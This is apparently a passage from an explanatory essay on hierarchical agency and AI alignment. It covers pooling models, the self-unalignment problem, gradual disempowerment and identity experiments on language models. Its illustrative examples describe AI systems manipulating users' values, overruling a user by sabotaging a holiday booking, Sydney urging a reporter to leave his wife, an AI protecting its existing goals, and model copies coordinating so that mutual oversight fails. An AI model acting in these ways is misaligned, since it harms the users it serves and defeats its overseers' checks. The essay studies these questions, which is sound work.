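The pair, however, has no joint intent when both flip, because no utility function makes flipping uniquely best. Each of the four possible results has a probability of one quarter, so the pair's expected utility is the average of four numbers. That average can't exceed the largest of the four, which the pair could have got for certain by choosing that result. If both choose heads instead, a utility of 1 for two heads and 0 for everything else makes their choice uniquely best, so an observer can ascribe joint intent.

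The difference is geometric. Each joint decision corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the four results. The four pairs of definite choices are the corners of a tetrahedron, and a pair of coin flips is its center. A utility function sets a direction in this space, and the best decision is the point furthest in that direction. A corner can be the single furthest point, but the center can't. Mathematicians call points like the corners exposed points. In Kosoy's model, if nothing else about the world is uncertain, an observer can ascribe intent to exactly those decisions that lead to exposed points of the whole shape.

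The model treats individuals and groups the same way and gives beliefs and goals to both, so it meets two of the requirements. But two strangers who both happen to choose heads pass its test for joint intent, although they have coordinated on nothing. The model also covers only a single decision, so it can't describe a cult that gradually changes its members. Kosoy called it "extremely simplistic" and thought a full theory would first need a better theory of single agents.

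### Agents as probability distributions

The most developed model comes from outside the group. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, by Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Ngo, represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The paper appeared in 2025 and then at a major machine learning conference in 2026. As in active inference, the agent gives high probability to the outcomes it favors. An outcome's utility to the agent is the logarithm of that probability.

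The paper compares two ways to combine agents $P_1, \dots, P_n$ with weights $\beta_i$ that add up to 1:

$$P_{\text{lin}}(o) = \sum_i \beta_i P_i(o) \qquad P_{\text{log}}(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

The linear pool is an ordinary weighted average. The logarithmic pool is the geometric average that Dietrich uses for beliefs, and $Z$ rescales it so the probabilities add to 1. A member gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution.

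A logarithmic pool can make every member better off, as in this invented example about choosing dinner. Ana gives Italian food 90%, Thai 8% and sushi 2%, while Ben gives Italian 90%, Thai 2% and sushi 8%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives Italian 91.8% and the other two 4.1% each, which raises both Ana's and Ben's expected utility from −0.375 to −0.360. The linear pool leaves Italian at 90% and gives the others 5% each, which lowers both expected utilities to −0.417. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that no linear pool can make some members better off without making others worse off.

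With only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool can't make everyone gain either. If Ana gives Italian 60% and Ben gives it 90%, the pool gives it a probability in between. Both favor Italian, so Ana gains because the pool makes it more likely than she did, and Ben loses because the pool makes it less likely than he did. Everyone can gain only if there are at least three outcomes, and even then some sets of agents can't all gain under any weights.

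Under this measure of gain, some of the apparent benefit of cooperation is just the benefit of narrowing down to a favorite. Ana would score −0.105 if she always got Italian food, and she could arrange that without Ben by being more decisive.

The result closest to Kulveit's concerns is that an agent can benefit without all of its parts benefiting. Suppose Ana consists of two equally weighted parts. One gives Thai 60%, Italian 38% and sushi 2%, and the other wants almost nothing but Italian. Their logarithmic pool is Ana's distribution. The part that likes Thai scores −0.75 under its own distribution, −0.99 under Ana's and −1.07 under the pool with Ben, so it loses from the dinner even though Ana gains. Similarly, a department could gain from a merger that leaves some of its staff worse off.

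This model meets the requirement for consistent types better than the others. A pool of agents is itself an agent, and pooling in stages gives the same result as pooling everyone at once if the weights match. But Lee, Kondor and Ngo also prove that any agent can be split into any number of different parts, so the mathematics doesn't identify which parts a real mind or company has.

The model is less expressive than Kulveit wants. An agent's preferences in it are also its expectations, so the model can't represent an employee who hopes a product will succeed but expects it to fail. The pool is also determined entirely by its members and their weights, so the model can't represent a company with a goal of its own about its employees' loyalty.

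Lee, Kondor and Ngo do reason from the whole to its parts in one place. Users have found that training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out a hostile persona. This is called the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. In the paper's mathematical model, if someone gives more weight to a friendly part while the whole must stay nearly the same, an opposing part must gain weight unless other friendly parts lose it. The theorem describes how weights balance among the parts of a distribution, and the three do not claim to have found such parts inside a real network.

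Ngo prefers to call such agents "coalitional", partly because a hierarchical theory need not be scale-free, as Ngo writes in a comment under *Hierarchical Agency*, whereas coalitions are usually made of smaller coalitions. A political alliance, for example, is made of parties, which are made of factions. The word also fits Ngo's interest in whether a mind keeps several goals. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo considers reasons a very intelligent AI might not end up with one simple goal, such as that it may try to protect the goals it already has. The dispute is mostly about emphasis, because Kulveit also wants a scale-free theory. But "coalition" suggests members who joined by agreement, so it poorly describes a cult or an internal dictatorship.

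### The unfinished dialogue

Kulveit presented his dialogue with Claude as the first part of a longer conversation, and told Claude that he hoped to return to the formal concepts later. Neither a second part nor a formalism for hierarchical agency from the group seems to have appeared by late 2026. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists five by Kulveit. The closest to the subject are two workshop papers from 2024 on agents with limited rationality.

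Others who work on the problem also consider it open. Hallgren writes in *Open Questions In Collective Agency* (2025) that people can watch cells organize into organs and traders form markets, but have no basic theory to predict when a collection will become an agent or how robust that agent will be.

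## Why would the theory matter for aligning AI, and who disagrees?

Kulveit told Filan that the lack of a theory of wholes and parts shows up in many places. His most fully developed example is an ordinary one, in which an AI serves a single person.

### Serving someone who wants conflicting things

Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023) argue in *The self-unalignment problem* that the usual goal of alignment, an AI that does what a person or group wants, has no clear meaning for a person whose parts want different things. In their toy model, a person has parts with different wants, a model of the world that the parts share, and a rule that aggregates the wants into actions. "What the person wants" could then mean the rule's output, the wants of each part, or the output of some better rule.

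Suppose three parts of a man vote on how he should spend Saturday. Two of them rate going to the office at 6 and seeing friends at 5. The third rates the office at 0 and friends at 10. The office wins the vote two to one, but seeing friends has the higher total rating, 20 to 12. An AI that follows the vote should help him get to work, while an AI that serves his parts should perhaps talk him out of it. By the second standard, the man isn't aligned with himself when he follows the vote and goes to the office.

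Kulveit and rosehadshar think both approaches go wrong. An AI that serves the output neglects the part that lost the vote, and it may learn that it can win more approval by changing the parts. For example, if the man stopped caring about his friends, the vote for the office would be unanimous. In their own example, someone asks an assistant for help becoming more productive, and the assistant makes them care less about friends, family, sports and art.

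An AI that serves the parts of a person can end up overruling the person. For example, someone asks an AI for a nice place to go on holiday with their partner. The AI simulates years of the user's inner dialogue, concludes that the user secretly wants to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a fight.

Developers could also train a large model to represent the whole person, including all their wants and the rule for combining them, and then make the model more capable. Kulveit and rosehadshar see this as the default if everyone ignores the problem. Some wants may be harder to compute than others, so they may not grow in proportion, and the result could depend more on the training process than on what the person originally wanted. They have a similar complaint about the result behind Critch and Russell's cake-dividing robot, in which weight shifts toward whoever predicts better.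 A part that uses its limited computing power to work out a complicated value has less left for predicting the world, so parts with simple values would tend to gain weight, which they call "somewhat cruel".

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group warned in 2022 that, under some definitions of alignment, even a successfully aligned AI would have a reason to make people more consistent. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the 2023 post, noted that becoming more self-aligned is generally very good for a person. But an AI under pressure to produce consistency might take the easiest route, and deleting a want is often easier than reconciling it with the others. Distinguishing deletion from reconciliation is the same unsolved problem as in the cult example.

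Another commenter, avturchin, proposed avoiding human values and having the AI do what it is told without causing damage. Kulveit answered that doing what someone says is roughly the same as serving the output of their aggregation rule. Almost any action also carries some risk of damage, so an AI that strictly avoided causing damage might do nothing. Charlie Steiner, who favors taking into account people's preferences about their own preferences, was not troubled that this could lead to many different stable outcomes, because he thought plenty of them were good. Kulveit worried instead that people who don't understand the process they have set up will end in a bad place. He said he would trust humans who deliberated for thousands of years, but not a series of GPT models that deliberated and then decided how to train their successors, and Steiner replied that this was fair enough.

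These exchanges support the claim that self-unalignment is a real problem for alignment, but they give less support to the claim that a theory of hierarchical agency is the way to solve it. In the toy model, the parts are only sometimes agents, and the bad outcomes don't depend on whether they are. In the comments, Micah Carroll described a formal study of reward functions that change and that AI systems can influence. That study covers much of the worry about manipulation without involving superagents.

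### An AI with conflicting aims

Developers also give conflicting aims to the AI itself. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit suggests thinking of a trained AI as made of "smaller AIs", one of which tracks helpfulness to the user, another harmlessness, and so on. These parts interact, which may change the whole, especially if the AI helps prepare the data for its own further training. He compares this to a person who grows up and decides that some childhood wishes were foolish. A more intelligent AI might decide the same about some of its aims, and nobody has specified which ones it should keep.

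A commenter on the 2022 announcement reached a similar view through shard theory, an account of how learning systems acquire values. If training rewards a network for manipulating people, solving math problems and helping people, different regions of the network may specialize in each and come to hold different values. Kulveit thought these "shards" were basically the same as the agent-like parts in his own theory. The commenter was more hopeful, though, arguing that if values are spread over a range instead of having one true form, an AI's values could overlap usefully with a person's without matching them almost perfectly.

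Kulveit's usual example of unresolved conflict is Sydney, the persona of the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023. In a long conversation with a *New York Times* reporter, Sydney fantasized about hacking, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Most people took this as plain misalignment. Kulveit told Filan he didn't want to dispute that, but he said almost everything Sydney did also fits some reading of what people wanted from it.

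The reporter presumably wanted to keep his marriage, but he also wanted a shocking story, and the chatbot's declaration of love gave him one. Kulveit and rosehadshar reduce Microsoft's instructions to three: avoid illegal or offensive content, be helpful, and be engaging. The declaration met the third. Some parts of Microsoft wanted attention, some feared bad publicity, and some cared about shareholder value. A commenter, Mazianni, added that the reporter had brought up the Jungian idea of a "shadow" self and asked the chatbot to play along.

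The example shows that many kinds of behavior can be called "aligned" when nobody has said whose wants count or how to combine them. It doesn't show that Sydney guessed what the reporter was after, and Kulveit and rosehadshar say they are not claiming that. People could also see that the conversation had gone badly without a new theory. The theory would be more useful when the outcome looks fine but it is unclear whether the AI settled the conflict fairly.

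The best-known proposal for settling such conflicts is coherent extrapolated volition, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field. Under this proposal, an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Kulveit and rosehadshar think it is "barking up the right tree", but consider it a list of wishes that nobody has translated into training objectives and code. When Kulveit asked Filan what the proposal's equations look like, Filan answered that there aren't any.

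Kulveit doesn't expect the problem to solve itself, and he doesn't want to leave it to AI assistants of roughly human ability, because they may already represent some wants more easily than others. He still sees no good answer, but he has since written that existing AIs already extrapolate a lot from human values, with results that sometimes seem surprisingly sane, so people may get lucky.

### States and companies that no longer need people

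Kulveit's remaining argument is about superagents that already exist, such as companies and states. They do most of their thinking with human brains, and he believes this is a large part of why they treat people well. Workers and citizens are useful, so they have bargaining power. A company could gradually move its thinking to AI and remain the same agent, with the same goals, while the people in it became less important to it.

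Kulveit's analogy is with countries rich in oil or diamonds, which tend to be less democratic. A government that gets its revenue from a mine depends less on its citizens. Filan pointed out that Norway has a lot of oil and Australia has enormous mines, yet both are democracies. Kulveit answered that such countries typically had decent institutions before they had the resources, that he expects only a correlation, and that individual countries are weak evidence about whether the mechanism is real.

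That is a fair answer, but it makes the analogy less alarming. Today's democracies will also have established their institutions before advanced AI arrives, so they might turn out like Norway. The better reason for concern is that AI might replace more of what people do for a state than oil does. Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army, and AI might do those jobs too.

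*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) develops this into a general argument about the economy, culture and the state. These systems serve people's interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on their work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to labor for over a century. If AI does the work, most income no longer goes to workers, so they have less to spend and less influence over what the economy produces. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has little reason to represent its citizens.

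Each system can also weaken the others. People might try to protect their economic position through politics, but companies that profit from AI would have more and more money to spend on politics too. People might stay rich but lose their say over where the economy goes, or, worse, AI systems might outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford basic needs. Neither outcome requires an AI to seize power, and Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent either.

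Companies have begun to move some of their thinking to AI. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Claude also rated the work, and an AI company is not a typical company. The figure shows how fast this first step can happen, but it doesn't show that a company treats people worse afterwards.

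*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms in this and a similar scenario, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. More important for the case for hierarchical agency, Kulveit and colleagues argue almost entirely from familiar ideas about wages, taxes and incentives. People can understand the danger and work on taxes or voting rules without a formal theory, though one might eventually help explain what it would take for a superagent to stay kind to people it no longer needs.

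### What counts as one AI?

All these arguments assume that we can tell where one agent ends and another begins. Kulveit questions this assumption for AI in *The Pando Problem* (2025). Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Whether it is one organism or thousands depends on why someone is asking. Similarly, "the AI" might mean a single conversation, a trained model, a family of models under one name, or a character that developers could recreate in a different model by training that model on old conversations. It might even mean many similar AIs acting in loose coordination.

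Some plans for AI safety depend on what counts as an individual. Researchers often hope to set AIs against each other, with one checking another's work, but what game theory predicts depends on who the players are. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hard because each hand's player knows too much about the other's plans. Copies of one model might have the same difficulty, and could coordinate without communicating if each expects the others to reason as it does. Kulveit advises researchers to check whether their conclusions hold under different assumptions about what counts as an individual, and ends by calling for a better theory of agency, "hierarchical, coalitional or collective".

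*The Artificial Self* (2026), a paper by Kulveit and coauthors, studies the same question with experiments, also described in the post *Models differ in identity propensities*. In one experiment, the researchers gave each of 15 language models from six companies one of seven descriptions of who it was. One description identified the model with its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and another with its character. The other five were controls, including a reworded version of the weights description and a version with contradictions added. Each model then rated a possible switch to each of the seven descriptions, shown unlabeled and in random order. The researchers ran every combination of model and starting description ten times.

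On a scale from −2 to +2, and leaving out ratings of the description a model already had, the average scores were:

| Description | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Weights | +0.59 |
| Weights, reworded | +0.58 |
| Character | +0.58 |
| Professional role | −0.02 |
| Member of a research program | −0.81 |
| List of rules | −0.96 |
| Weights, with contradictions | −1.72 |

The near-identical scores for the two wordings suggest that the models responded to meaning rather than phrasing. Kulveit and coauthors conclude that coherent identities with natural boundaries are more stable. In a follow-up by another researcher, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* (2026), coherent descriptions again did better on average across 4,200 trials with five models. But when a model started with a contradictory description, that description got the highest average rating in 36 of 48 setups. Two of the models,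 GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, accounted for most of this effect.

Both studies measure what models write when asked to rate a description, and companies train their models in how to talk about themselves. The results make it plausible that developers can influence where an AI draws its own boundary. Neither study tests whether an AI has parts that are agents, or how it would treat those parts.

### Is aligning one AI a separate problem?

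Yudkowsky rejected the group's whole approach in a comment on its 2022 announcement. He saw little connection between the problems the group wanted to study together, such as aligning an AI with its developers and aligning AI labs with governments. He called the first problem "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal" than the rest, and different in kind. It would be a disaster if an employee sold a lab's code to China, he argued, but preventing that takes none of the skills needed to build a very intelligent machine that doesn't kill everyone. He thought nobody had a plan for building such a machine, and that people were drifting toward easier problems and then drawing diagrams to connect them to the hard one.

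Kulveit replied that they disagreed about how continuous AI progress would be. He thought Yudkowsky imagined a sharp line between weak AIs, which can't kill anyone or help with alignment, and strong ones, which could help but will kill everyone by default. Kulveit expected mostly gradual change, in which the most powerful AI is still weaker than the rest of the world combined, and politics becomes strange well before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. An entire ecosystem of humans and AIs would then need aligning. He admitted that he would be much more pessimistic about his own work if he shared Yudkowsky's assumptions.

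Another commenter, who had reacted much as Yudkowsky did, denied that continuity was the crux and guessed that Yudkowsky would too. Kulveit responded with a list of questions meant to show the connection, such as whether the technical problem changes if 30,000 people work on it rather than 300. Nobody in the thread worked through the list. Kulveit didn't answer another complaint, that "continuity" combined claims someone could accept or reject separately, such as that AI will improve slowly and that weak models can help with alignment.

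By late 2026, some of what Kulveit expected had happened. AI was doing a growing share of AI research, and no lab had been able to overrule everyone else. But this is evidence about the period before very powerful AI, and Yudkowsky's claim is mainly about what happens when it arrives. Continuity also doesn't answer the objection that the problems are unrelated. It is a reason to work on several of them, but not to expect one theory to cover them all.

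*The self-unalignment problem* gives a better answer, because it finds conflicting wants within the relationship that Yudkowsky considers central. Kulveit and rosehadshar accuse the tradition he started of leaving out almost everything about the people an AI is supposed to serve. Vladimir Nesov responded with a reason someone might leave this out on purpose, citing the principle that the first very powerful AI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops other AIs from destroying the world. Such a narrow task hardly requires the AI to settle anyone's inner conflicts. Kulveit didn't reply to Nesov. He and rosehadshar do argue in the post that moderately powerful AIs already have to deal with these conflicts and will keep having to as AI develops. That is a good reason to study the conflicts now, but it doesn't prove that they are what makes powerful AI dangerous.

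### Do the parts have to be agents?

The most skeptical reader of the 2024 dialogue asked if the key question was still whether the agent at the top of the hierarchy is aligned. Kulveit replied with his example of the Tea Appreciation Society, which is above its members in the hierarchy but weaker than they are. This shows that a higher agent need not be more powerful, but the reader could ask about the most powerful agent instead. Kulveit's best reply would then be his argument about states and companies, since the most powerful agent may itself be made up of many others.

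The same reader worried that the culture of AI alignment leads people to rely too much on mathematics. Kulveit gave an example of why he prefers mathematical specifications. A developer can define "surprise" as a mathematical distance between two probability distributions, or can tell a model in words to make what it reads less surprising. He expects the verbal version to give strange results under heavy training, because the model's understanding of the words would shift. The example explains why a formal definition of kindness would be valuable, but gives no reason to expect that one exists. Kulveit did not respond to the point about the field's culture.

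Kulveit also left the reader's last objection unanswered. He had said he expects the first AI with general human-level abilities to be a composite in the way a human mind is. The reader thought this was a poor model of both the AI and the human mind, and argued that such an AI will have separate components with different abilities and tendencies, but that few of them will behave much like agents. If so, conflicting aims could still cause all the trouble Kulveit describes, but a theory of agents made of agents would be the wrong tool for studying those conflicts inside a single AI, though it might still apply to companies and states.

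Kosoy, whose toy model tests when a group has a joint intention, was not entirely convinced by the hierarchical framing but agreed that someone should work out when a system of agents counts as one agent. Depending on the answer, researchers might be able to treat a person as a single agent after all and ignore the parts.
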